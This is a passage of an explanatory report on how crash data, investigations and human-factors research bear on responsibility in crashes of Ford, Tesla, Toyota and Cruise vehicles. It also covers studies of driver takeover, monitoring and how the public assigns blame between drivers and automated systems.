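| Event data recorder | Speed, pedals, braking and seat belts in the last seconds | Police and experts with commercial equipment | Fire or severe damage |
| Automation and driver-camera modules | System state, detected objects, the driver's gaze | Often only the maker | Failed or very short recordings |
| Maker's server logs | Mode changes, alerts, earlier trips | The maker | Gaps in transmission, or an owner who opts out |
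| Street, home and dashboard video | The car's path, signals and brake lights | The camera's owner | Overwriting after days or weeks |
| Phone and medical records | Distraction, illness, alcohol or drugs | The driver, and police with consent or a warrant | Delay in testing or seizing the phone |

Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in an event data recorder belongs to the car's owner or lessee, and other people generally need consent or a court order to retrieve it. The act does not cover logs stored on the manufacturer's servers. An injured pedestrian who wants those logs usually has to sue first and then demand them from the company as evidence.

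### Gaps in the Ford records

The first of the two Ford crashes resembled the commuter's collision with the van. One night in February 2024, a Mach-E in BlueCruise, its hands-free mode, hit a Honda stopped in the center lane of an interstate in San Antonio, Texas. The Ford was traveling at 74.7 mph, and the Honda's driver died.

San Antonio police downloaded data from the event data recorder, which had recorded no braking, no pressure on the accelerator and no attempt to steer away. Automatic emergency braking was switched on but never triggered, which shows that the driver had not disabled it and that the system had not recognized a hazard. Ford then decrypted the data from the driver-camera module with a tool that is not commercially available. In the last five seconds before the crash, the driver had looked ahead three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total, and had spent much longer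 looking at the center screen. The driver-monitoring system had nonetheless classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

The BlueCruise module should have stored sensor detections and images of the road, but it recorded nothing. Ford suggested that the module suddenly lost power, but police video showed the car's hazard lights flashing afterward, and the NTSB could not explain the failure. One stream of data to Ford's servers had stopped five and a half minutes before the crash, and another stopped six seconds before it. As a result, nobody knows whether the system failed to detect the Honda or detected it and dismissed it.

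The same module worked in the second crash, in Philadelphia eight days later, but it kept only two seconds of data from before the impact, with low-resolution pictures. By design, neither car stored the speed limit its system had detected or whether the feature that adjusts speed to that limit was on. The missing data mattered in Philadelphia, where the driver was doing 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone.

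Federal rules require makers to report such crashes, but Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum. The NTSB wants NHTSA to require all new cars with Level 2 features to record when the system is available, when it is engaged and when an attempt to engage it fails, along with faults and alerts to the driver. Without such a rule, each maker decides what to store, and injured people have little evidence to use against a maker that stores minimal data.

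### Katy, Texas

At about 8 p.m. on June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 reached a mandatory right turn at the end of a residential street in Katy, near Houston, but went straight and crashed through the front of a house. Martha Avila, 76, who was standing in the front room, died of her injuries. The driver, Michael Butler, was delivering food. According to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026), he told police he had been using Full Self-Driving, Tesla's Level 2 system. He said he remembered changing the music and had eventually "passed out."

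The NTSB confirmed part of this. Its preliminary report of July 15, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), found that Butler had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent. The car crashed at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

Butler had agreed to a download of the car's data, and court records describe the crash in more detail. He pressed the accelerator near a stop sign and rolled through it, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026). At the next turn, the system signaled left and began to turn the wheel that way, according to Fox 26 Houston's *Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident*. Butler allegedly pressed the accelerator again, the wheel turned right, and the car headed for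 the house. It reached 73 mph, hit a curb and left the ground. The data showed no pressure on the brake pedal in the last minute. Investigators found no mechanical fault, and Electrek's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash* adds that they ruled out a stuck pedal and a floor mat as causes.

Three explanations fit these records. One is that Butler sped up on purpose. Electrek reports that prosecutors are citing his Google searches, such as "Tesla fsd too timid," as evidence of this. Another, which Electrek favors, is that he kept a foot on the accelerator to speed up a hesitant system, then panicked and pressed the wrong pedal. Butler himself says he lost consciousness, in which case his foot may have stayed on the pedal. Hospital tests found no seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or common street drugs, but a brief faint might not show up in such tests. The pedal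 press at the stop sign suggests he was awake seconds earlier, which makes a faint less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Fox 26 Houston reports that the accelerator reached 100 percent within six seconds, while Electrek reports that it stayed down for about six seconds. The full log should show whether the pedal was pressed gradually or stamped on and held down, which might help establish what happened.

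Who was steering is also less clear than some coverage implied. The headline of Condon's *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (2026) said that investigators had found a human steering, but the NTSB had reported only that the driver pressed the accelerator. Evidence in the lawsuit over a fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida, showed that pressing the accelerator in Tesla's older Autopilot overrides the speed control but leaves the automatic steering and emergency braking on. Marquette Law School's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* is uncertain whether the newer system works the same way, but considers the word "overridden" probably somewhat misleading. Electrek believes that the software was steering until Butler cancelled its turn. Data on the torque at the steering wheel when it went right would help show whether he did.

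The NTSB's finding matched what Tesla had announced four days after the crash. Covering Katy News called this independent confirmation, but it was only partly independent because Tesla and the NTSB both relied on data from the same car. Their agreement is good evidence that Tesla described the data accurately but weaker evidence that the data is correct, although security video confirms the car's path. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* concluded that the finding cleared the software. The NTSB had not drawn that conclusion, and by early December 2026 it had not announced a probable cause.

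On July 1, Harris County prosecutors charged Butler with manslaughter, which carries a sentence of two to 20 years in prison. *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026) reports that Avila's daughter and son-in-law had already sued both Butler and Tesla for more than $1 million plus punitive damages. They accuse Tesla of gross negligence and of failing to warn that its self-driving systems were defective. After the arrest, their lawyers said they would obtain the crash data and analyze it themselves.

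### Spring, Texas

An earlier Tesla crash in the same county was also first reported as involving automation. In April 2021 a Model S left a residential road in Spring, hit a tree and caught fire, killing the owner and a passenger. Rescuers found the driver's seat empty. Shepardson and Jin report that local police said they believed nobody had been in it during the crash, and that account spread widely.

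The fire had destroyed the car's main data storage, so investigators relied on other evidence. Video from the owner's home showed him getting into the driver's seat. The NTSB (2021) tested a matching car on the street and found that its adaptive cruise control would switch on there but its automatic steering would not, because the street had no lane lines (Fortune, 2023). Autopilot needs both functions, so it could not explain the crash. Cruise control alone could not explain it either, because the matching car reached only about 30 mph with it on and accelerated more gently than the crashed car had, according to Electrek.

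The crashed car's event data recorder survived in a damaged module and showed a top speed of 67 mph and an accelerator position of up to 98.8 percent. The driver's seat belt was fastened, and the pedal had moved in a way the NTSB called "consistent with driver activity," CBS News reported. The steering wheel had bent under an impact, and the NTSB (2021) concluded that both front seats had been occupied. The driver had apparently climbed into the back after the crash.

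In its final report, *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire*, the NTSB attributed the crash to excessive speed and the driver's impairment by alcohol and two sedating antihistamines. The NTSB took 22 months to reach this conclusion. Some of the most useful evidence, including the home video, the bent wheel and the tests on the matching car, did not depend on the recorder.

Investigators ended the dispute about Autopilot's role in the Spring crash by showing that it could not have been on. In the Katy crash the system was on, so the data has shifted the dispute to why the driver pressed the pedal and how the car should have responded.

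### Toyota and the reliability of the recorder

Drivers complained that cars accelerated by themselves long before cars could steer themselves. In 2009 and 2010, Toyota recalled millions of vehicles because floor mats could trap the accelerator and some pedals stuck. Many drivers instead suspected the electronic throttle. In these cars, the pedal signals a computer to open the throttle rather than pulling a cable.

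NHTSA asked NASA engineers to investigate. Over ten months, they analyzed more than 280,000 lines of software code and exposed cars to electromagnetic interference. In February 2011 the two agencies reported finding no electronic flaw that could open the throttle far enough to cause dangerous high-speed acceleration. NHTSA still considered the mats and the sticking pedals the only known defects behind such incidents, and it thought many of the other drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. NASA's engineers added that their failure to find proof of an electronic cause did not mean one was impossible.

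In 2013, an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable in *Bookout v. Toyota*. Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry had sped down a highway exit ramp and crashed, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. The car left long skid marks, which suggested that Bookout had been trying to stop. Michael Barr, a software expert who had studied Toyota's source code for the plaintiffs, testified that a single corrupted bit of memory could shut down the task that controlled the throttle and leave the throttle open, and that the backup systems might not catch the failure. He also testified that NASA had mistakenly believed that error correction protected the memory. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard. The two sides settled before the jury could consider punitive damages.

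Toyota objected, correctly, that nobody had shown this failure happening in Bookout's car, but a fault of this kind may vanish when the computer restarts. The jury only had to decide what had more likely than not caused one crash, and it had skid marks as supporting evidence. NASA was looking for a flaw that could explain many complaints.

The case matters for automated vehicles because a recorder stores a number sent by another computer and does not observe the driver's foot directly. If that computer has frozen, it may keep sending an old value, so the log may show an untouched brake even if the driver was pressing it. A maker cannot fully answer the accusation by producing the log, since the claimant also disputes its accuracy.

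Investigators can also test the accusation in other ways. Most electronic pedals have two sensors that produce different voltages, so a simple electrical fault usually shows up as a mismatch between them. Brake lights on a neighbor's video, skid marks or the imprint of a pedal on a shoe can support or contradict the record. Video that shows only a speeding car is less useful, because a pressed pedal and a software fault would look the same from the street. In Katy, where investigators reported no mechanical fault, anyone who disputes the 100 percent reading will need evidence such as a sensor mismatch or lit brake lights. General suspicion of the software is a weak argument, because drivers are known to press the wrong pedal by mistake.

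### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

Cruise's data described the crash of October 2, 2023, almost to the hundredth of a second, but the authorities had to rely on the company to show them that data.

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the events from a law firm's report and a technical analysis, both of which Cruise commissioned. He warns that the technical analysis is heavily redacted and that readers should assume both documents present Cruise as favorably as possible. Koopman is not neutral in disputes over car software either, having testified as an expert for the plaintiffs in *Bookout*.

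A driverless Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The robotaxi's software had been tracking her and predicted that she would be out of its path in time, so the robotaxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in its lane. The software had also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it was not programmed to consider whether the two might collide.

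The Nissan hit the pedestrian at 21.7 mph, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. The Nissan's driver later fled. The robotaxi's camera captured the impact, but within a second the software lost track of her, and it then identified her as a pedestrian only intermittently.

She came into the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the second impact, about 21.5 feet ahead of it. The robotaxi was traveling at 18.4 mph, or 27 feet per second. According to the technical analysis, it would have missed her if it had started to brake at once. By a rough calculation, hard braking at 0.8 times the acceleration due to gravity stops a car from that speed in about 14 feet, which leaves a little over a quarter of a second for the system to react. Instead, the car sped up slightly. It sent the brake command a quarter of a second before the impact, because something was in the road ahead, and hit her at 18.6 mph.

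The front left wheel ran over her, and the car stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. One-twentieth of a second later, the car began to pull over to reach a minimal risk condition, dragging the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Remote staff connected to the car during this maneuver, too late to prevent it. The car stopped again only because her body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault in the vehicle's movement. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. A side camera had her legs in view throughout.

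The technical analysis found no hardware or software failure, so the problem was one or more performance limitations. The law firm stressed that the crash would not have happened without the Nissan. That makes the Nissan's driver a factual cause of everything that followed, but Koopman replies that an automated car has to cope with other people's mistakes. The argument about the Nissan is even weaker for the dragging, which began after the robotaxi had stopped.

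More than 100 people at Cruise, including the chief executive, knew about the dragging by the time the company briefed regulators and the press the next day. City officials saw the full video and discussed it. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said Cruise had not told it about the dragging and that it found out from another agency. Cruise's lawyers attributed this partly to a poor internet connection during the meeting. Journalists saw a video that ended at impact. Cruise left the dragging out of both its one-day and ten-day written reports to NHTSA, and two senior employees had approved a draft that omitted it.

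On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, and the company soon recalled 950 vehicles. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise cut 24 percent of its workforce. In 2024 Cruise paid $112,500 to settle with the California Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million under a consent order with NHTSA. It also admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. In return, federal prosecutors deferred the case. In December 2024 Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business.

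All three financial penalties were for what Cruise had told the authorities, not compensation for the injuries. They were small for a company of that size, and losing the permits cost it far more. The sanctions give other operators a reason to disclose everything early, but a regulator may still not know what is missing from a video.

### Probable cause and legal responsibility

The NTSB investigates to prevent further accidents, and under its rules it does not determine anyone's rights or liability. Its findings of "probable cause" can therefore seem unhelpful to a court. In the San Antonio crash, the board found that the probable cause was the driver's distraction, which it attributed to overreliance on the system. It listed as contributing factors the Ford system's inability to detect and respond to the stationary car and the position of the Honda, whose driver was drunk. The board did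 not assign percentages of fault, which a jury applying comparative fault must do.

Federal law also bars NTSB accident reports, which contain the board's conclusions, as evidence in civil suits for damages. Courts can still admit its investigators' factual reports, and the investigators can testify about what they observed. Each side then hires its own experts to interpret the same data. The bar exists partly because the board depends on cooperation from companies, as it did when Ford decrypted the modules. Tesla is a party to the Katy investigation, alongside the sheriff's office, and supplies technical help. The board's rules exclude lawyers for injured people and for insurers from the investigation. Avila's family may therefore have to wait for evidence that Tesla, their opponent, already has.

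Even a complete and accurate log cannot establish whether the design was reasonable. In San Antonio, the logs show that the car did not brake. Ford explained that it had designed the adaptive cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph. It feared that the car would mistake signs and bridges for vehicles and brake suddenly in fast traffic. The owner's manual did not mention this limit. An injured person could argue that the limit was a design defect and that Ford failed to warn of it, and Ford could answer that phantom braking also kills people. Settling that argument takes evidence about sensors, costs and alternative designs, which the car does not record.

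Investigators can estimate what a different design would have achieved. A new federal standard requires automatic brakes that can keep a car travelling at 62 mph from hitting a stationary vehicle. The NTSB calculates that this means braking at least 146 feet away. If the San Antonio car had braked at that distance from 74 mph, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph. The board cites research estimating the risk of serious or fatal injury at roughly 76 percent for an impact at 74 mph and below 1 percent at 39 mph. These figures are useful for assessing causation, but they do not show that Ford should have fitted such brakes in 2022, before the standard existed.

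The NTSB sometimes criticizes a design directly. In Philadelphia it listed Ford's poor integration of speed control with the automation as a contributing factor, because the system let the driver go 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. A civil jury could not see that conclusion, so the victims' experts would have to establish the point again. Similarly, the Katy data may prove that the car followed the pedal input, but Avila's family would need other evidence that a reasonable maker would have limited the car's power on a 30 mph street with a house straight ahead.

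## Experiments on supervising an automated car and on blaming its driver

Even a complete log of what a driver did in the last seconds before a crash cannot show whether an ordinary person would have done better. The driver of a Level 2 car has to watch a system that seldom makes a mistake, and the user of a Level 3 car has to take over from the system at short notice. Researchers have tested how well people do these tasks, mostly in driving simulators. Fewer studies examine whom members of the public blame when supervision fails, which is relevant to any case where a jury divides the fault.

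### Why watching is harder than driving

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer moving around a clock face and report the rare occasions when it made a double jump. They missed more jumps after the first half hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. A commuter who watches a car steer itself along a familiar highway has much the same task.

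Complacency means relying on automation more than is warranted. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026) links it to the change from actively controlling a system to passively supervising one that very rarely fails. Supervisors also become worse at predicting what the system will do and at taking in new information, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. When something goes wrong, they may not understand the cause or know how to fix it.

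Part of the problem is physical. A person who steers looks where the car should go, and the hands follow the eyes. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) explains that automatic steering breaks this link. It cites an experiment in which drivers who had just taken over from automatic steering swerved further around an obstacle, with less time to spare before they would have hit it, than drivers who had been steering all along. According to *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* (2025), drivers in hands-off Level 2 cars also let their gaze wander more and glance less often at the places where hazards appear.

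These effects make a good system harder to supervise than a poor one. A car that drifts out of its lane every ten minutes keeps its driver alert. The commuter's car may have followed traffic correctly for a year before it encountered the van, and each uneventful trip gave the commuter more reason to look up less often. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) adds that partial automation can weaken drivers' sense of responsibility for what the car does, though they remain legally accountable. Jurors heard expert evidence on complacency at the Miami trial over the Key Largo crash.

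*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* reports a field trial in which 29 people used cars with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, for four weeks of ordinary driving. In the last two weeks, they were more likely to be distracted or to have both hands off the wheel with the system on than when driving manually. Two of the three groups became less attentive with the system over time, while the third was inattentive with it from the start. Drivers choose when to switch the system on, and may do so on easy stretches where they would have glanced at a phone anyway. This weakens the comparison with manual driving but explains less of the change over time.

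### How long a takeover takes

Takeover time runs from the takeover request, or from the hazard's appearance if the car gives no warning, until the driver intervenes, usually by braking or steering. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The 520 average times, one for each set of conditions, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

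The high figures are poor measures of how fast people can react. The longest average, about 20 seconds, comes from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. In another experiment, people told to brake for a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds. Zhang and colleagues therefore separate a driver's ability to take over quickly from the motivation to do so. A lawyer would be misusing the range by quoting either end as evidence of what a driver could have done in an emergency.

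Comparisons within single experiments are more useful in court. Holding a phone or tablet added an average of 1.33 seconds to takeover time. People were a second faster the second time they had to take over, and most of the experiments tested the same people repeatedly, so the published averages probably understate how long a driver's first takeover takes. A few studies suggest that drivers respond about 1.4 seconds faster to a sound or vibration than to a visual request alone. Age had no consistent effect, perhaps because older drivers are more cautious and respond promptly even when they don't have to.

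Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 meters per second) toward a stationary truck, and asks its driver to take over when the truck is seven seconds, or 194 meters, away. If the car holds its speed until the driver brakes hard, at 0.8 times the acceleration due to gravity, it then needs 49 meters to stop.

| Takeover time | Distance covered before braking | Distance left | Result of hard braking |
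|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 seconds (lowest average) | 19 m | 175 m | Stops with 126 m to spare |
| 2.72 seconds (overall mean) | 76 m | 119 m | Stops with 70 m to spare |
| 5 seconds | 139 m | 56 m | Stops with 6 m to spare |
| 6 seconds | 167 m | 28 m | Hits the truck at about 66 km/h |

The typical driver stops easily, but anyone who needs more than about 5.2 seconds to take over hits the truck. Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, so a system designed around the average will fail some drivers. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to estimate crash risk or to decide how much warning is safe. Crashes come from the extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

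Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on how much warning drivers should get before taking over. Experiments commonly use seven seconds, but the recommendations they tabulate range from 5 to 15 seconds. They propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. In the studies they compared, takeovers took 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended warning left another 6 seconds. More warning is not always better, because drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm.

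At 100 km/h, a car travels 278 meters in the ten seconds of warning that Germany's motor transport authority considers necessary, so it would have to recognize a situation it cannot handle from that far away. It can do this for the end of a mapped highway, but not for a mattress that falls off a trailer. A maker can therefore promise a long warning before planned handovers but may be unable to give one in an emergency.

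### Recent tests in simulators and on roads

Drivers who respond promptly to a warning can still crash. Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, put 113 drivers in a simulated Level 3 car on a divided highway at 110 km/h. The drivers read from a side screen for about six minutes, then got eight seconds' warning of a stationary vehicle in their lane while two faster cars approached in the other lane. Fifty drivers crashed, usually into the first of the faster cars. Most of the others braked hard and waited for both cars to pass.

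The researchers wanted to know who would fail, so they picked a scenario that they expected to divide the participants about equally. The 44 percent crash rate is therefore not an estimate for real roads. A model based on tests of the drivers' abilities predicted the outcome correctly about 71 percent of the time. Drivers with good spatial memory, good hand-eye coordination or high annual mileage did better. Negligence law compares a driver with a reasonable person and makes little allowance for a poor memory, so some people could do their best in a takeover and still fall below the legal standard.

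*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test at 100 km/h with seven seconds' warning, and analyzes 466 takeovers by 57 drivers who had been doing memory tasks of varying difficulty in varying amounts of traffic. Drivers who knew what was going on around them responded sooner. How well they then handled the car depended more on spare capacity, meaning how far their ability exceeded what the situation demanded. A driver who is logged as braking quickly may therefore still have had no idea what was in the next lane.

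UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems* reports on a test of another simulated Level 3 car, with 72 participants. Drivers who received a timely warning had a 6 percent probability of collision, compared with up to 52 percent for those who received none. Two real cars tested in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) gave almost no warning before leaving their lane. One alerted the driver 0.56 seconds beforehand and the other 0.47 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels less than 16 meters in 0.56 seconds. A maker could hardly blame a driver for reacting too slowly to such an alert, though it could still argue that a Level 2 driver should have been watching instead of waiting for alerts.

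The largest recent body of evidence comes from everyday driving. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers from Level 2 systems by 364 drivers. They excluded those made only to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, and examined 6,206. In about two-thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off, though usually by less than a tenth of a second.

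The danger often kept growing after control returned to the driver. Wang and Zhou measured it by time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off, and in 78.5 percent of these the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

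If a car hits something one second after its automated system disengages, its log will show that it was under manual control at impact, even though it may already have been too late for the driver to avoid the crash by braking. Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 of the most dangerous takeovers. In 97 of them, a vehicle that was plainly visible on video was missing from the recorded signals, appeared in them late or was recorded in a way that didn't match the video. Wang and Zhou could not tell whether a sensor, the tracking software or the maker's controller caused these discrepancies.

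In the same data, however, drivers were more likely to take over when the car was approaching the vehicle ahead faster than a model of human braking would have allowed, so evidently many of them were paying attention. But the recordings come from cars fitted with openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system that can also log what a factory system does, and people who install it are probably keener on the technology than the average commuter.

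### What simulators cannot show

Only five of the 129 experiments in the 2019 meta-analysis used real cars. Nobody can be hurt in a simulator, and participants in an experiment know that something is going to happen. In the seven-second test by Liang, Kästle and colleagues, the takeover request came 30 to 60 seconds after each drive began. That is enough time to distract someone with a memory task, but far too little to produce the complacency that builds up over months of ownership.

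These differences can make responses faster or slower, since expecting an event makes people faster, while the lack of real danger may make them slower. Liang, Calvert and van Lint calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from four manufacturers' reports of 1,143 takeovers in real vehicles, less than half the figure in the meta-analysis. Many of the drivers were probably trained testers, so the lower average does not show that ordinary owners are quick.

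In *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues used a test track to check a finding from simulators that people drive worse just after a period of automated driving, and worse still after a long one. Seventeen drivers followed another car toward a road-work zone, sometimes manually and sometimes after automated driving. They all took over in good time, nobody crashed, and the length of the automated period made little difference. The sample was small and the drivers were asked early to take over, but the result is a reason to be cautious about applying simulator findings to a particular crash.

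Researchers can also hide a human driver in a real car and tell the participant that the car is driving itself. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026), in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, did this with eight professional driving assessors in Dutch traffic jams. The assessors were allowed to look away in the "Level 3" car, but they mostly kept watching. They were experts on a short trip with a researcher beside them, so their behaviour is closer to what an examiner would want than to what a tired owner would do. The paper also cites road research in which drivers who were asked to take over needed at least 15 seconds before they looked at the road ahead as much as in normal driving, so having hands on the wheel after three seconds doesn't prove that a driver has understood the scene.

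### Driver monitoring, lockouts and names

If people supervise an automated car poorly, the car can monitor them. Older systems check for hands on the wheel, while many newer ones use a camera to track the driver's eyes or head. The monitor that misjudged the Ford driver in San Antonio used a camera.

Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, tested a driver monitor that worked as intended. Forty-five people each made five 25-minute city drives in a simulator with a hands-free Level 2 system. The monitor warned them if they looked away from the road for more than five seconds continuously, or for a total of ten seconds within any thirty. These limits follow a United Nations regulation and a European safety-rating protocol. A driver could still look away for almost a third of the time without a warning, and a car at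 50 km/h covers 69 meters in five seconds.

In both studies by Nkusi and colleagues, the system at some point failed without warning. The researchers call the number of critical responses alarming and conclude that current monitoring may not be enough to keep such systems safe over the long term. Drivers did better if the car had earlier asked them to take over when it reached its limits. This experience kept their trust realistic and their eyes on the road. A manufacturer that removes every small interruption to make the product smoother may therefore make drivers less aware of its limits.

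Drivers supervising an automated car can fail to intervene even when they are watching the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 76 people supervise a very reliable system on a test track for half an hour, until the car ahead pulled aside to reveal a stationary car or a large bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and, for some, their hands on the wheel. Despite these reminders and clear instructions about the system's limits, 21 drivers hit the object while looking at it, because they expected the car to avoid it. A manufacturer with a working driver monitor and a thorough manual may therefore still face evidence in court that a foreseeable share of drivers will not intervene.

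A lockout disables the system for the rest of the trip, or for longer, after repeated inattention. This gives drivers a reason to avoid warnings, but they may learn to do so with quick glances at the road. In the Munich simulator, looking at the road for a fifth of a second was enough to cancel a warning about one long glance away. Nkusi and colleagues did not compare drivers with and without a lockout, so their results cannot show whether a lockout improves attention or only compliance.

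Designers can also give the driver more to do. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, surveyed owners of four Level 2 systems for *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on when the driver adjusts the steering within the lane, while the General Motors and Tesla systems in the survey stopped steering. The evidence is tentative because people who buy a Tesla differ from people who buy a Nissan, and the survey relies on owners' accounts of their own driving.

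Product names affect what people believe about a system. In *What's in a name?*, an earlier IIHS survey, Teoh (2020) gave about 2,000 drivers the names of Level 2 systems without the makers' names. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48 percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33 percent for any of the other four names. In a 2020 experiment, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety introduced the same system to some people as "AutonoDrive" and to others as "DriveAssist". In the first group, 42 percent said the name suggested that the car could drive itself, compared with 11 percent in the second. But the two introductions also differed in how much they stressed the system's limits.

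Neither study shows that a name causes crashes. An owner who has driven a car for six months has better information than its name, and that experience might correct a false belief or, if nothing has gone wrong, strengthen it. The findings are more useful for a claim about what an ordinary consumer would expect of the product, and for lawmakers who restrict how companies market these systems.

### How people divide blame between a driver and a machine

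*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) is the usual baseline for research on blame. It described cars with a primary driver who controls the car and a secondary driver who can step in. Either driver could be a human or a machine. The arrangement resembles emergency intervention when a machine backs up a human, and Level 2 driving when the roles are reversed.

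Participants read about two kinds of fatal crash. In a "bad intervention", the primary driver was on a safe course, but the secondary driver steered the car off it and killed a pedestrian. In a "missed intervention", the primary driver headed toward a pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to swerve. Only the secondary driver erred in the first crash, whereas both drivers erred in the second. One of the studies, conducted in May 2017 with 779 American participants from an online labor platform, added cars with a single driver and varied whether people judged the car itself or the company that made it. All participants rated how much each party had caused the death, how much blame it deserved and how competent it was.

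When only one driver had made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both had made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than the human. Awad and colleagues feared that juries would therefore be too lenient toward faulty automation in shared-control cars, and that lawsuits alone would not push makers to fix it. They suggested that it might be necessary to rely more on national safety rules.

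The commuter's crash is a missed intervention, since the car failed to brake and the commuter failed to notice. Given these results, a jury might assign the commuter more than the 60 percent in the earlier example, even if the evidence against the car's design was strong. If prosecutors are right that the driver in the Katy crash overrode a car that was about to turn, that crash is closer to a bad intervention by the human. The experiment's results would then imply that people will mainly blame the driver, and a bias in favor of machines isn't needed to explain why.

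Beckers and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their 2022 paper, *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb blame for a system they had little control over.

### A survey of ambulance crews

People may blame the human even when the vehicle is supposed to need no driver. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (Yamazoe and Yamaguchi, 2026) reports a survey of 34 fire service personnel at one station in Himeji, Japan. Respondents were asked to imagine ambulances so automated that nobody on board had to touch the wheel or pedals, and then to say who would be most responsible for a crash.

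| Most responsible party | Normal driving | Emergency driving |
|---|---|---|
| Crew on board | 21 | 19 |
| Driving system or its manufacturer | 8 | 9 |
| Fire department | 5 | 6 |

Eighteen of the 34 participants chose the crew in both situations, giving it about 85 percent of the total responsibility on average. The type of driving hardly changed participants' judgments, and 30 named the same party both times. Their feelings about the technology changed more. In emergencies, they were more anxious and thought automation would do less for safety, with standardized effects of about 0.6 and 0.5, conventionally considered medium.

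Surprisingly, people in the job would take the blame for a vehicle they were not driving. They may have been thinking of professional duty, since a crew is responsible for its patient and its vehicle whatever happens. One respondent would refuse to use automated mode if drivers might be held responsible for crashes that happened in it.

Even if the 34 respondents were a random sample of Japanese crews, the true share blaming the crew in normal driving could be from about 45 to 76 percent. The questionnaire did not describe a particular crash, say whether anyone could have intervened, or define "operational responsibility". Normal driving always came first, so some people may have repeated their first answer to be consistent. Only one respondent had ever ridden in a highly automated vehicle.

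### Where the findings conflict

Several studies find that people judge companies more harshly when the car is automated. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi summarize a 2016 experiment by Li and colleagues in which people held manufacturers and the government more responsible for a crash when the car drove itself than when a human drove. In three experiments reported in *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, De Freitas, Zhou and colleagues (2023) described crashes in which the automated car was not at fault. People still considered its maker more liable than a human driver, or the maker of a human-driven car, in the same position. The automated car drew their attention, and they imagined ways it might have avoided the collision.

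Zhai, Wang and Liu found in 2023 that people assign less responsibility to humans as cars become more automated, partly because they think the human has less control. In 2024, the same researchers reported that people still hold the occupants of fully automated cars partly responsible, because they expect occupants to foresee possible harm.

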